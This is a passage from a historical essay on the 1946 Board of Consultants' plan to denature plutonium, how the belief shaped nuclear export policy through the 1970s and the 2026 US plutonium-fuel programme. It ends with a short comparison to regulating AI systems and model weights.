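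The Board's plan would have put every nation in that position, because the only large stocks in national hands would have been denatured fuel. With no weapon-grade plutonium at hand, a government that decided to break the treaty would have had to choose between a poor bomb soon and a good bomb years later, and a frightened government might have chosen the poor one. If it had prepared in advance, other nations could have had far less time to respond than the two or three years the Board expected.

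Americans are having much the same dispute in 2026 about fuel for new reactors. The Department of Energy has chosen several companies, including Oklo, for further talks about using plutonium left over from the Cold War. A vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, has warned that thieves could steal plutonium separated from used fuel and make a weapon from it, according to RadWaste & Materials Monitor. An opinion article in Scientific American argues against Oklo's plans to export its technology, on the grounds that this would spread weapons-usable plutonium around the world.

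Marsh and Stanford answered a similar objection to an earlier American programme by saying that its plutonium would always stay mixed with other elements and would be useless for weapons without further processing. That processing would take a thief or a government some time. But ordinary chemistry can remove other elements, which is why the Board had looked for an isotope.

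## What the belief in denaturing did to nuclear policy after 1946

After the Board of Consultants' plan for an Atomic Development Authority failed, officials and reactor companies came, over the next thirty years, to use the Board's argument about plutonium to defend national ownership under inspection, which the Board had rejected. It is less clear whether the argument changed what governments did or only what they said. The evidence on this is thin for the 1950s and much better for the 1970s.

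### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries contribute uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would help bring electricity to poor regions. The proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. The United States went on to give away research reactors, lend money for power reactors and train foreign physicists and engineers, including 1,100 from India by 1974.

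This generosity seems to have come more from fear of a Soviet attack than from a belief in denaturing. Officials who thought that power reactors made harmless plutonium would have had little reason to worry about exporting them, but NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) describes planners worried about Soviet bombs. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb twenty times as powerful as its first, and American strategists dreaded the day when the Soviets could destroy the hundred largest American cities in one attack. An international fuel bank would draw material out of both countries' stockpiles, and the United States had far more to spare.

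Eisenhower asked Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, how to keep the contributed material out of bombs. Strauss suggested dissolving it in so much liquid that the material for a single bomb would fill a supertanker. Dilution had the same purpose as denaturing, but ordinary chemistry could undo it. It also covered only the material in the bank. Neither man had considered the plutonium that the reactors would make, as Soviet officials pointed out in private talks in March 1954.

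The State Department then studied the problem and recommended that the new agency run the fuel plants itself. In 1956 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, tried to require countries that received power reactors to hand over their used fuel. India, the Soviet Union and others objected, and Washington told him to give way. NuclearPolicy101 attributes the retreat to Eisenhower's wish to get the agency founded, the belief that economical nuclear power was at least a decade off, and the administration's preoccupation with the Soviet stockpile. Some American officials clearly thought the plutonium in used fuel was dangerous, since they had proposed a remedy. The Atomic Energy Commission had rejected the idea of denatured plutonium in 1952.

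A lingering belief in denaturing may still have made it easier to make concessions. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976) that remnants of the belief encouraged governments to rely on inspection. For the 1950s, however, this is an inference from much later statements, and American uranium exports count against it. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the United States exported large quantities of highly enriched uranium in the 1950s and 1960s, although nobody claimed that it was denatured. A government willing to do that could be careless with plutonium even without believing in denaturing.

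Governments shared the chemistry just as freely. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, France described its method of extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States released a great deal of data on its own method, PUREX. India built a separation plant with the help of an American company and had made plutonium metal by 1965.

### What the exporters said in the 1970s

By the early 1970s, companies were selling whole plants for separating plutonium. France sold one to Japan in 1971 and agreed in 1974 to sell one to Pakistan, and West Germany included one in a nuclear deal with Brazil in 1975. People who defended such sales, or the use of plutonium as fuel, now argued openly that the plutonium's mix of isotopes was a barrier to using it in weapons.

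Wohlstetter collected examples of the belief in denaturing. France's ambassador to the United Nations, Louis de Guiringaud, told the Security Council in June 1976 that plutonium from the power reactors France was selling to South Africa "could not be used for military purposes". A Swedish government committee wrote that plutonium from the country's reactors could make only "weak and probably unreliable nuclear charges". Officials of Kraftwerk Union, the West German reactor company, suggested that a military weapon needed plutonium that was 98% plutonium-239. According to Jones, that was true of American weapons only until 1949. By 1951 the United States was using plutonium with 5.5% plutonium-240.

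American officials made similar statements. In 1975 the foreign aid agency assured a congressman, in a letter about loans to countries such as India, that power-reactor plutonium was "not optimum material for explosive uses".

These statements show that officials used the belief to justify nuclear exports and aid, but not that the sales depended on it. The belief probably mattered most in making the sales respectable. Reactor manufacturers were losing money and already had a strong motive to find foreign customers. AEG-Telefunken, a part owner of Kraftwerk Union, lost about $274 million on nuclear sales in 1974 alone, and Wohlstetter regarded the separation plant as an inducement in the Brazilian deal.

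### How the qualifications disappeared

Scientists had begun to state the claim with more confidence before the Board adopted it. The physicist Leo Szilard tentatively suggested the idea in March 1945. In June the Franck Report, in which Chicago scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, stated flatly that denaturing would make fissile material useless for military purposes. Glenn Seaborg signed the report even though he had commented on an early draft that plutonium could not be denatured by diluting it with stable isotopes, a comment Wohlstetter found in Franck's papers.

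In 1946 the Board restored some of the caution. The twelve scientists who issued the April statement went further, ending with a warning that denaturing "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare", a sentence preserved with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Thirty years later the exporters had dropped that warning, along with the Authority, its licences and its ownership of the separation plants.

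They also now expected ordinary power reactors to denature their own plutonium, instead of receiving denatured material from an international body. This would happen because operators leave fuel in long enough for plutonium-240 to build up. In practice, fuel often had to come out sooner. Leaking fuel rods forced the operator of the Dresden-2 reactor in Illinois to unload its first core early. That core held nearly a hundred bombs' worth of plutonium, with a fissile isotope content of 89 to 95%. At Tarapur in India, 97% of the fuel unloaded by September 1975 had leaked. A government that wanted purer plutonium could also unload its fuel early and claim that a fault had forced it to.

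Most of the people who knew that denaturing did not work were in the weapons laboratories, where secrecy rules kept them from publishing the figures. From an official history released in 1961, outsiders could learn that plutonium-240 had caused trouble at Los Alamos and see why someone might believe in denaturing, but they could not learn how large a premature explosion would be. In 1970 Carson Mark, who still worked at Los Alamos, warned that the "old notion" of harmless reactor plutonium had been "dangerously exaggerated", but he could not give the numbers that would have proved it.

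The nuclear industry had a strong reason to prefer the old belief in denaturing. Known uranium reserves in the late 1940s came to only 2,000 tons, so engineers planned from the start to reprocess used fuel, separating out the plutonium and uranium, and to use the plutonium as new fuel. They kept to that plan even after prospectors found plenty of uranium. Jones quotes a lecturer on reprocessing who in 1967 recalled wondering whether to look for a new job when Canadian engineers said that reprocessing was unnecessary. The remark was only a joke, but it supports Jones's view that many of the experts governments consulted depended on plutonium for their careers.

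Henry Sokolski, a nonproliferation specialist who knew Wohlstetter, recalls that Wohlstetter wanted governments to "stop making our mistakes hereditary". Each generation passed on the claim about denaturing in a shorter form than it had received.

### Two memos in the National Archives

In September 1976 Wohlstetter, Arthur Steiner and Gregory Jones, of the Californian research firm Pan Heuristics, found the two 1945 memos in which Oppenheimer and Groves estimated the yield of a bomb that went off early. The government had declassified Groves's memo in 1972 and Oppenheimer's in 1974. Secrecy explains most of the thirty years in which nobody used this evidence in public. For the last two years anyone could have read both memos, but the people who understood them were not free to point them out, and others had no reason to look.

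Wohlstetter used the memos to answer the European claims. Even a bomb that went off as early as possible would kill people across nearly a square mile, so it was wrong to call it "weak". He thought "unreliable" was hardly better, because a weapon's effect depends on much more than its yield. The Hiroshima bomb was less powerful than the Nagasaki bomb but killed twice as many people because of differences in terrain, weather, aim and where people lived.

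Some officials had begun to argue instead that a government would find it cheaper to build a special reactor for weapon-grade plutonium. Wohlstetter replied that a country with a power reactor had already paid for it and would compare only the extra costs. If the country also separated plutonium for fuel, bomb material would cost it almost nothing, and it would not have to decide in advance to build a bomb.

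Wohlstetter's larger point was about warning time. Turning separated plutonium into metal for a weapon would take about a week, in a laboratory costing about $1.4 million. Extracting plutonium from fresh fuel that contained it might take another small laboratory, costing $235,000. Extracting it from used fuel would take a shielded plant costing $75 million to $100 million. He concluded that plutonium should stay in the used fuel. A government with a separated stock could come within days or hours of a bomb without breaking any agreement, and inspectors could only confirm that the stock was there.

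The Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the weapons laboratories, first wanted to reclassify the information, according to Jones. When it found it could not, it decided to speak before Wohlstetter published. In mid-November 1976 Carson Mark and Robert Selden gave briefings on the use of reactor-grade plutonium in bombs. In July 1977 the government disclosed the 1962 test. Jones took part in these events and his account favours his own side, but the order of the dates supports it.

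### Why Ford and Carter turned against separation

President Ford announced on 28 October 1976 that the United States would no longer regard separating plutonium as a necessary step in nuclear power, and that separation should not go ahead unless the world could control the risk of weapons. On 7 April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial separation indefinitely.

The memos cannot have started this change. Ford spoke before the November briefings and before Wohlstetter's article appeared. He had ordered a review of nuclear policy that summer, and Carter had called for a moratorium on sales of separation plants in May. Pan Heuristics had warned the government about separated plutonium in a December 1975 report, before anyone on the team had seen the memos. Jones credits that wider analysis with a major change of policy under Carter. He claims less for the memos, writing in *The Evolution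 of the Methodology for Quantifying the Predetonation Probability and Yield* (2019) that their publication "helped to change" policy, which seems about right.

India probably did more to bring the subject to the two presidents' attention. In May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful device, using plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada and run with American heavy water. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the Indian programme and was married to Albert, wrote that no exporting country had seriously tried to deal with the danger of separated plutonium until Ford's statement. But the test provided no evidence about denaturing, because the plutonium came from a research reactor well suited to making weapon material. From the test alone, an exporter could still argue that power reactors were different, but the memos and briefings refuted that argument.

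Separation was also a poor investment by then. General Electric had spent $64 million on a plant in Illinois and abandoned it before it ran. Another plant, at Barnwell in South Carolina, had cost $250 million, five times the original estimate, and was still unfinished. The expected shortage of uranium had shrunk too. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission had forecast 300 gigawatts of American nuclear power by 1985, but by 1976 the government expected 145 at most. Wohlstetter calculated that even free separation would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2%.

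A private study group financed by the Ford Foundation gave Carter further support in March 1977. Its report, *Nuclear Power: Issues and Choices*, recommended against using separated plutonium as fuel (extracts reprinted in Edwards 1998, *Findings on Plutonium*). Two members of the group, Harold Brown and Joseph Nye, had already joined Carter's administration.

Neither the French sale to Pakistan nor the German sale to Brazil was completed. Jones thinks the American disclosures added to the pressure on both exporters. That is plausible, though the French cabinet had begun to reconsider its exports in September 1976, two months before the briefings.

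### Attempts to rescue the idea

Many people outside the United States did not accept the correction. In 1978 and 1979 ministers in at least three technically advanced countries were still saying that power-reactor plutonium was much worse for making bombs. In 1993 Lady Chalker, a British Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that it was "not suitable" for weapons, and the Foreign Office had to withdraw the statement ten days later. According to Jones, a director of Tokyo Electric Power said the same year that making a bomb from such plutonium would be "like building a plane with iron".

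Carter had hoped that a joint technical study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, would persuade other governments to stop separating plutonium. It ran from October 1977 to February 1980 and involved more than forty countries. Its working groups studied ways to make fuel harder to misuse, such as never fully separating plutonium from uranium or leaving it dangerously radioactive. They concluded that technical measures could do a lot to stop thieves but only a little to stop a government that owned the plants. France, Britain, Japan and West Germany went on with their plans for plutonium. The evaluation did not produce the agreement Carter wanted, but it also gave no support to the hope that plutonium could be made safe.

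Other engineers tried a different isotope, plutonium-238, which was supposed to spoil a bomb with heat instead of stray neutrons. Used fuel contains neptunium-237, which turns into plutonium-238 after it captures a neutron, so an operator could extract the neptunium and add it to fresh fuel. The proposals of the late 1970s aimed at plutonium with 10 to 15% plutonium-238, and sometimes nearly 20%.

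Plutonium-238 gives off about 567 watts per kilogram. At 15%, it would add some 85 watts to each kilogram of the mixture, compared with about 2 watts from a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium. Six kilograms of the mixture would produce roughly 500 watts, enough heat to cause a bomb-maker real trouble. Weapon designers replied that a competent builder could manage the heat. The idea had two further drawbacks. Half of any plutonium-238 decays in about 88 years, so the protection would fade while the plutonium-239 remained. Neptunium can also be made into a bomb, so a country would have to separate a weapon material to protect its plutonium. Engineers have since suggested various versions, but Jones writes that nobody has put one into practice.

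### The inspectors' rule

International inspectors never adopted the exporters' view. The IAEA's 1972 standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows an exemption for plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238, but a government has to ask for it. Even the most ambitious heat scheme would have fallen far short of 80%. The agency counts 8 kilograms of any other plutonium as an amount that could make a bomb, whatever its mix of isotopes.

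Some advocates have asked the IAEA to relax its checks on reactor-grade plutonium. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the agency, writes in his foreword to Jones's book that it consulted the countries with nuclear weapons and decided against it. He reads this as a tacit admission that the material works in bombs.

The rule does not solve the problem of warning time. The agency's one-month target for detecting diversion also covers separated plutonium, but Wohlstetter estimated that a prepared government could turn this plutonium into weapon metal in a week. In early 2018 Japan still held about 2.7 tonnes of plutonium in a chemical form that Jones thinks its engineers could convert in days or weeks. Japan has no known weapons programme, and the inspectors have good records of the material. If it disappeared, the inspectors could tell other governments, but perhaps not soon enough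 for those governments to act.

Jones also sees the belief in denaturing in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which required Iran to redesign its Arak reactor so that it would not normally make weapon-grade plutonium. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the negotiators did not rely on the plutonium's isotopic makeup alone. The agreement also required Iran to send the reactor's used fuel abroad and barred it from separating plutonium for fifteen years.

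### American plutonium policy in 2026

President Reagan lifted Carter's ban in 1981, but no American company found it worthwhile to separate plutonium from commercial fuel. President George W. Bush tried to revive reprocessing in 2006 with the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, but the programme built no commercial plant. Its defenders called fears about reactor-grade plutonium "overblown" in The Science Council's *Bombs, reprocessing and reactor grade plutonium*.

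The present attempt starts with plutonium from dismantled weapons. The United States has more than 50 tonnes that it no longer needs for defence, and until 2025 it was diluting and burying some of it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop and to look for ways to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, including in reactors that would power AI data centres, as CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* explains. A department memo that July proposed giving the industry 25 tonnes, according to E&E News' *DOE chooses companies for possible use of plutonium to fuel nuclear reactors*. The October programme offered about 20 tonnes, as Nuclear Engineering International's *US plutonium fuel partners in advanced talks* reports.

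The department chose Oklo and four other companies for negotiations in April 2026, a spokesperson said in S&P Global's *US DOE negotiating with reactor developers to use surplus plutonium for fuel* (2026). It formally announced the names on 22 June. One of the programme's aims is to encourage American technology for recycling used fuel, according to *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026). This aim brings back the question that Ford and Carter faced.

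Supporters of using the plutonium as reactor fuel argue mainly that other fuel is in short supply. Many new reactors need more enriched uranium than American plants can make, and imports from Russia are due to end in 2028. Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, calls the plutonium a "bridge fuel" in Latitude Media's *DOE advances talks to fuel advanced nuclear reactors with old plutonium*. The Department of Energy responds to concerns about weapons risk by saying that companies must submit detailed security plans and accept binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

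Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has asked the president to cancel the programme. He says that 20 tonnes is enough for about 2,000 bombs, and that the government has never before made weapon-grade plutonium available to private companies. His estimate works out to 10 kilograms per bomb, which is cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb used about 6. He also objects that Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, used to sit on Oklo's board. Clarke notes that Wright sold his shares before taking office.

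Neither side can argue that this plutonium is denatured, at least until it has spent time in a reactor, because it is already weapon-grade. As fresh fuel, it would be in the form that Wohlstetter thought a small laboratory could handle. The dispute is therefore about physical security, material accounting and the example the United States sets. Ernest Moniz, a former Secretary of Energy, warned in 2025 that allowing plutonium fuel could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technology useful for making them. Markey and two Democratic colleagues said it was contradictory to separate plutonium at home while discouraging it abroad. The department's security rules may well protect the plutonium at American sites, but they would not apply to a foreign government that built its own separation plant and cited the American one as a precedent.

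## The plan's other technical assumptions and its means of correcting errors

The Board of Consultants based its plan on several technical claims, including the claim that fissile material could be denatured. The Board also had to persuade governments that anyone could make such claims with confidence in March 1946, eight months after the first atomic bomb test.

### The argument that enough was known

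The Board thought the public had swung from one mistake to another. After Hiroshima, many people believed the bomb depended on a few simple secrets that would never change. When they learned how fast the field was moving, many concluded that no description of it would stay true for long. A bill before Congress stated that too little was known to support political action, and a high official had reportedly predicted that people would soon get atomic energy from clay.

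In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Board argued that physicists already understood nuclear reactions well enough to design a control system. Many experiments had checked the main facts against one another. The Board expected new discoveries mostly to add to those facts, and it held that even ingenious inventions would have to obey them. It called such facts "firm anchor points" for a control system. The Board wanted arrangements that would hold for "the next decade or two", and it urged political leaders to test its conclusions with their own experts.

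This was sound as an argument about nuclear physics. But the plan also depended on things that laboratory measurements of nuclei do not settle, such as where uranium is found, how big a factory has to be, how well a bomb-maker can use poor material and how fast a determined government can work. The Board wrote "We know" about both uranium's unique role, which follows from physics, and the "vast" effort needed to make bombs, which depends on engineering. In the same chapter it predicted that engineers would make fissile material more cheaply and simply, so it had reason to expect that effort to shrink.

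### Uranium as the only starting point

Nuclei release energy on a large scale only when very light ones join or very heavy ones split. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, requires temperatures of many millions of degrees, and the Board saw no prospect of maintaining such reactions on earth. Among the heavy elements, uranium is the only natural starting point for a chain reaction, so an agency that controlled all the uranium would control everything else, including the use of thorium. Some commentators disputed this in the spring of 1946, and the twelve Manhattan Project scientists repeated it in their April statement, reprinted with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

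They were right about uranium. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Uranium 2024* (2025) still describes it as essential to fission power "of any kind."

The Board was less careful about fusion. It discussed only steady fusion of the kind that powers the sun, although Los Alamos physicists had studied a fusion weapon during the war. In November 1952 the United States exploded a fusion device with about 500 times the force of the Nagasaki bomb. A fusion weapon needs a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered fusion weapons too. But the invention greatly increased the damage a government could do with a small amount of hidden uranium.

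### Scarce ore

The Board expected the search for ore to get easier. If rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, the Atomic Development Authority's geologists could rule out one region after another, and the Board hoped they would need less access as they went on.

General Groves had secret figures that suggested otherwise. He chaired the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and Britain were buying up uranium. In a letter of 3 December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. But they had only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that might be worked, regardless of cost, in ten years or more. The rest lay in Russia and Argentina. He saw "no possibility" of the Trust gaining complete control of the world's uranium and thorium. A treaty might have achieved more,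 though the deposits would have been the same.

Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore unless it completely disregarded the cost. Stalin came close to disregarding it completely. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes him searching Central Asia for uranium while the population lived in poverty.

Fred Searls, the mining engineer on Bernard Baruch's delegation, also doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of ore. Wu concludes in *The Baruch Plan* that later discoveries of uranium in unexpected places mattered more than such objections. In December 1949 the general manager of the American Atomic Energy Commission said that adequate supplies, uncertain two years earlier, were now assured, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*. His staff had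 learned to process low-grade ore from Colorado.

As of January 2023, the world had 7,934,500 tonnes of identified recoverable uranium, according to NEA's *Sufficient uranium resources exist*. This would last about 120 years at the roughly 64,500 tonnes a year that today's reactors need, a rate given in Campbell's *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand* (2026). The latest international survey concludes that there is enough ore but that investment in mines is a concern, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026).

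Plentiful ore makes an inspector's job harder. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. That is about 0.15% of what the world's reactors now use in a year, so an Authority supplying today's industry would need extremely accurate accounts to be sure that nobody had diverted enough for a weapons programme.

The Board had called the opening of any unauthorised mine a "red light". That rule still works for a uranium mine, and poor ore even makes the mine easier to detect, because the miners have to move more rock. The rule works badly for a gold mine that also yields uranium. John Hancock, of Baruch's delegation, argued that a country whose economy depended on such a mine would never accept international ownership of it.

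### Hiding a bomb programme

The Board was inconsistent about concealment. In its chapter on scientific knowledge, it said only that control measures could reduce the danger of a hidden bomb programme, and did not claim that hiding one was impossible. Later it wrote that the fact of such an effort "should be impossible to hide". This stronger statement was about a whole programme, from mine to bomb, with the Authority already at work. The Board reasoned that a government might camouflage one plant, but would have to hide many difficult undertakings at once to conceal a whole programme.

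The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (December 1946) listed signs that inspectors could look for. Enrichment plants used a great deal of power, and some reactors needed so much cooling water that they would probably stand beside rivers or lakes. Reactors and the chemical plants that served them also produced radioactive waste and needed thick shielding. The commission saw no technological reason to expect that plants would soon be small enough to escape notice, and it considered their size the best guarantee that aerial surveys would find them. The centrifuge later made size and power consumption unreliable signs of enrichment. Plutonium production is easier to detect, because reactors give off heat and the chemical plants still need shielding.

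Even a huge programme can surprise outsiders who have no right to inspect it. The Soviet Union built reactors and an entire industry to serve them, yet the historian Houghton recounts that its atomic test of August 1949 shocked American intelligence. According to Gordin, the United States had no agents in the country. The surprise was not a fair trial of the plan, because American inspectors had no right to enter Soviet plants or fly over them, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission insisted that the control agency have both rights.

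The Board planned no large-scale inspection except of raw materials. If the Authority suspected a plant that it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to admit inspectors. A guilty government could use the delay to clear the site, or refuse. Groves and James Conant, both members of Acheson's committee, told the Board it had played down inspection too much, and Conant considered freedom of access vital. David Lilienthal agreed to some changes, but Wu finds the final text still negative about inspection.

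### How soon a rival could have the bomb

The Board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that even a country with all the theory would need a major programme "surely lasting many years". It estimated that five to twenty years would pass before the American position changed profoundly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, less than three and a half years after the Board signed its report. Other forecasts, collected by Wu and Gordin, varied widely.

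| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant | 1945 | 1948–49 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the work was completely secret |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

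Acheson's committee thus included the people who made the best and worst forecasts. Oppenheimer was still writing in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", a prediction he later called a bad guess.

Gordin points out that people with more secret information tended to expect the Soviet bomb to take longer. Groves knew how much uranium the Trust had bought and how hard it had been to build the American plants. He was right that ore and industry would hold the Soviet Union back most, but he did not expect Stalin to sacrifice the rest of the economy, and he seems to have ignored what Soviet spies had learned. Gordin also complains that forecasters rarely said whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America.

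The same ambiguity partly excuses the Board. It gave a range of five to twenty years for other countries to catch up with the United States, and the Soviet Union had not caught up by carrying out one test. Still, few readers would have taken "many years" to mean the four years between the start of Stalin's crash programme and that test.

The error mattered for the timetable. The Board expected that governments would need a long time to agree on a charter, and that the Authority would then need years to take over mines and plants. If the Soviet Union had kept working on its bomb while it negotiated, it would probably have finished before the controls were in place.

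### A year's warning after a seizure

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a government that seized the Authority's plants on its own soil would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. This estimate assumed that the Authority would keep little material ready for bombs.

The wartime reactors at Hanford allow a rough check of the Board's estimate. A reactor makes about a gram of plutonium a day for every 1,000 kilowatts of heat. Each Hanford reactor was designed for 250,000 kilowatts, so it could make the 6 kilograms in a Nagasaki bomb in about 24 days, or enough for some 15 bombs a year, not counting the time needed to extract the plutonium and build the weapons. The estimate is reasonable if a government needed a dozen or so bombs, but too long if it needed only a few, and Japan had surrendered within days of the second bomb.

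The estimate also depended on denaturing. The UN commission warned that pure fuel could be in a weapon within days, which does not contradict the Board's estimate if the Authority had almost no pure fuel. The Board wanted the Authority's reactors to make denatured plutonium and its stocks to stay denatured as far as practicable. But denatured plutonium works in a bomb, so a government that captured a large stock could have had weak bombs as soon as it could shape the metal and assemble the other parts. If it had prepared those parts secretly, it might have needed only weeks.

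The Authority's own weapons laboratory would also have been worth seizing, because it would have had bomb designs and trained staff. It would have stood on some country's territory, but the Board omitted it from its list of things a government might seize, which included stockpiles, refineries, separation plants and reactors.

Spreading the plants among nations becomes riskier if the warning is much shorter than a year. A year would give other governments time to turn calmly to the plants on their own soil. With only weeks, the first government to act might have bombs before the rest caught up, so in a crisis each would have a reason to act first.

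### How the plan was meant to correct itself

The Board expected to be wrong about some things. One of its six requirements was that any plan be flexible enough to cope with new dangers and easy to extend or contract. The Board also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the line might move "in either direction".

The plan let the Atomic Development Authority study atomic explosives mainly so that it would learn when the line between safe and dangerous activities had to move. If a new material turned out to be usable in bombs, governments would then extend the controls to cover it.

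Such an arrangement suits future discoveries, but the error about denaturing plutonium was already in the plan, and the proposed order of work might have delayed its correction. The Board wanted laboratories to have small reactors with denatured fuel "even in the earliest days". But the charter might postpone the Authority's research on explosives, and the United States would not have to hand over its weapons information until that research began. The Authority could therefore have been leasing out denatured plutonium before it had the data to check whether denaturing worked.

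The Board's best protection was the delay of several years before the Authority would have enough fuel for national power reactors. If the Authority had the same data as the American Atomic Energy Commission, which rejected denatured plutonium in 1952, it might well have rejected it too before any large national reactor was running on it.

Somebody would still have had to approve the change, and the Board mentioned three possibilities without choosing one. If individual nations had to agree, a government could vote to keep its own reactors. If the Security Council decided, a permanent member might use its veto. If the Authority could decide alone, governments would have to build power stations knowing that an international agency could reclassify them.

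### Taking back what nations already had

In Section III of its report, the Board raised the hardest part of the problem, which was how to take an activity considered safe out of national hands once new discoveries showed it to be dangerous. It answered only that it believed such difficulties were "of manageable proportions" and that someone could devise techniques for dealing with them.

Section III contains some useful tools, although the Board did not combine them into an answer. The leases and licences would give the Authority a legal claim to the fuel and a right of access to the reactor, and the Authority could eventually shut down a power reactor by refusing to supply fresh fuel.

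None of this would recover the fuel already in the country. Even the smallest power reactor the Board had in mind, burning about 36 kilograms of fissile material a year, would hold at least six bombs' worth after each annual refuelling. Cutting off supplies would deprive the government of electricity but leave it with that material. The lease would make keeping the fuel illegal, but the Authority would have no force strong enough to recover it.

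A recall would also have given governments their strongest reason to keep the fuel, because the Authority would have had to explain to every government with denatured plutonium that the material could be used to make bombs. The Authority might instead have collected the plutonium at routine refuellings and explained afterwards, but it would then have been hiding a danger from the nations to which it was accountable, under a plan that promised an end to atomic secrets.

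Moving an activity from the dangerous list to the safe one takes only a new licence, but reversing the change means taking a working reactor, and the investment in it, from people who depend on it. Converting research reactors away from weapon-grade uranium has taken decades, even though most owners cooperated. The Board's claim that controls could easily expand to cover new raw materials was more plausible, because nations would not yet have built power stations that relied on them.

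### The plan without denatured plutonium

Most of the plan would still work without the proposal to denature plutonium. The Authority would still own every dangerous plant, and the mere existence of such a plant in other hands would still be a warning. Plentiful ore and small centrifuge plants would make violations harder to find whether or not denaturing worked.

The Authority could no longer count on a long delay after someone seized its plutonium. It would have to keep as little separated plutonium as possible, and separate more only when a reactor was ready to use it. The Board had already asked for small stocks, but keeping them small would now be much more important.

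Nations would have lost most of the atomic power that the Board had hoped to leave them, because uranium seemed too scarce in 1946 to support a large industry without plutonium. The Authority would have come close to the monopoly that the Board wanted to avoid.

Uranium ore was more plentiful than the Board believed, which would have helped here. At the start of 2025 the world had 418 operating power reactors with a capacity of 378 million kilowatts, according to Campbell. Nearly all of them run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. With that much uranium, the Authority could have leased low-enriched fuel to nations and taken it back after use. It would have had to enforce the returns strictly, because a large reactor leaves roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year in its used fuel. But nobody in 1946 knew there was enough ore for such an offer.

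Time magazine's claim that the plan's effectiveness depended on denaturing was therefore right about national power reactors but wrong about the rest of the plan. The twelve scientists described the role of denaturing more accurately when they wrote that it would widen the range of activities open to nations and make the controls more flexible.

A correct understanding of plutonium would not have saved the negotiations. The Soviet government objected to international ownership and inspection, and a plan based on that understanding would have needed more of both. American mining executives also opposed international ownership, and Baruch's advisers preferred to license private mines. Wu judges that the technical case for owning the ore was too weak to overcome traditional ideas of sovereignty and private property. If the Board had been frank about plutonium in 1946, agreement would probably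 have been harder to reach, because governments would have been left with fewer activities to run themselves.

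## Drawing the line between ordinary and dangerous AI systems

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence want to leave most AI systems alone and supervise a few closely. Much like the Board of Consultants in 1946, they need a test to distinguish the two groups while the technology is changing fast. Some of their advisers have looked to the Board's work for help.

### What AI writers have taken from the 1946 plan

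Most of the lessons that Zaidi and Dafoe draw for AI are political. They find that a shock such as Hiroshima can turn radical proposals into official policy, but that some supporters will be cynical and the support may not last. They also expect secrecy to play a central and perhaps harmful part. In a footnote, they call denaturing "not technically possible" but believed to be possible at the time. Denaturing partly works for uranium, however, and they excuse the Board too readily on plutonium, since Oppenheimer already had estimates bearing on the failure.

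*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear past for guidance on AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Board's idea of international control and argue that new technologies may need something equally ambitious, even though it would limit national sovereignty. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, so Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to reject any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead.

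Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI can be useful because of their differences, which critics say are too great for such comparisons to help. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, it is worth knowing why. This is a good reason to study a failed idea like denaturing, but it requires identifying which differences matter for a particular rule. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the 1940s provide only one case, and that a single large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs rather than treating the outcome as the main evidence.

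### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice when some of it is missing. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

Some developers publish the parameters of their models, so anyone can download the models, run them and train them further. The Atomic Development Authority could at least have refused to supply a reactor with more fuel. The developer of an open-weight model has no similar way to stop people who have downloaded it from using it, although they still need computer chips to run it.

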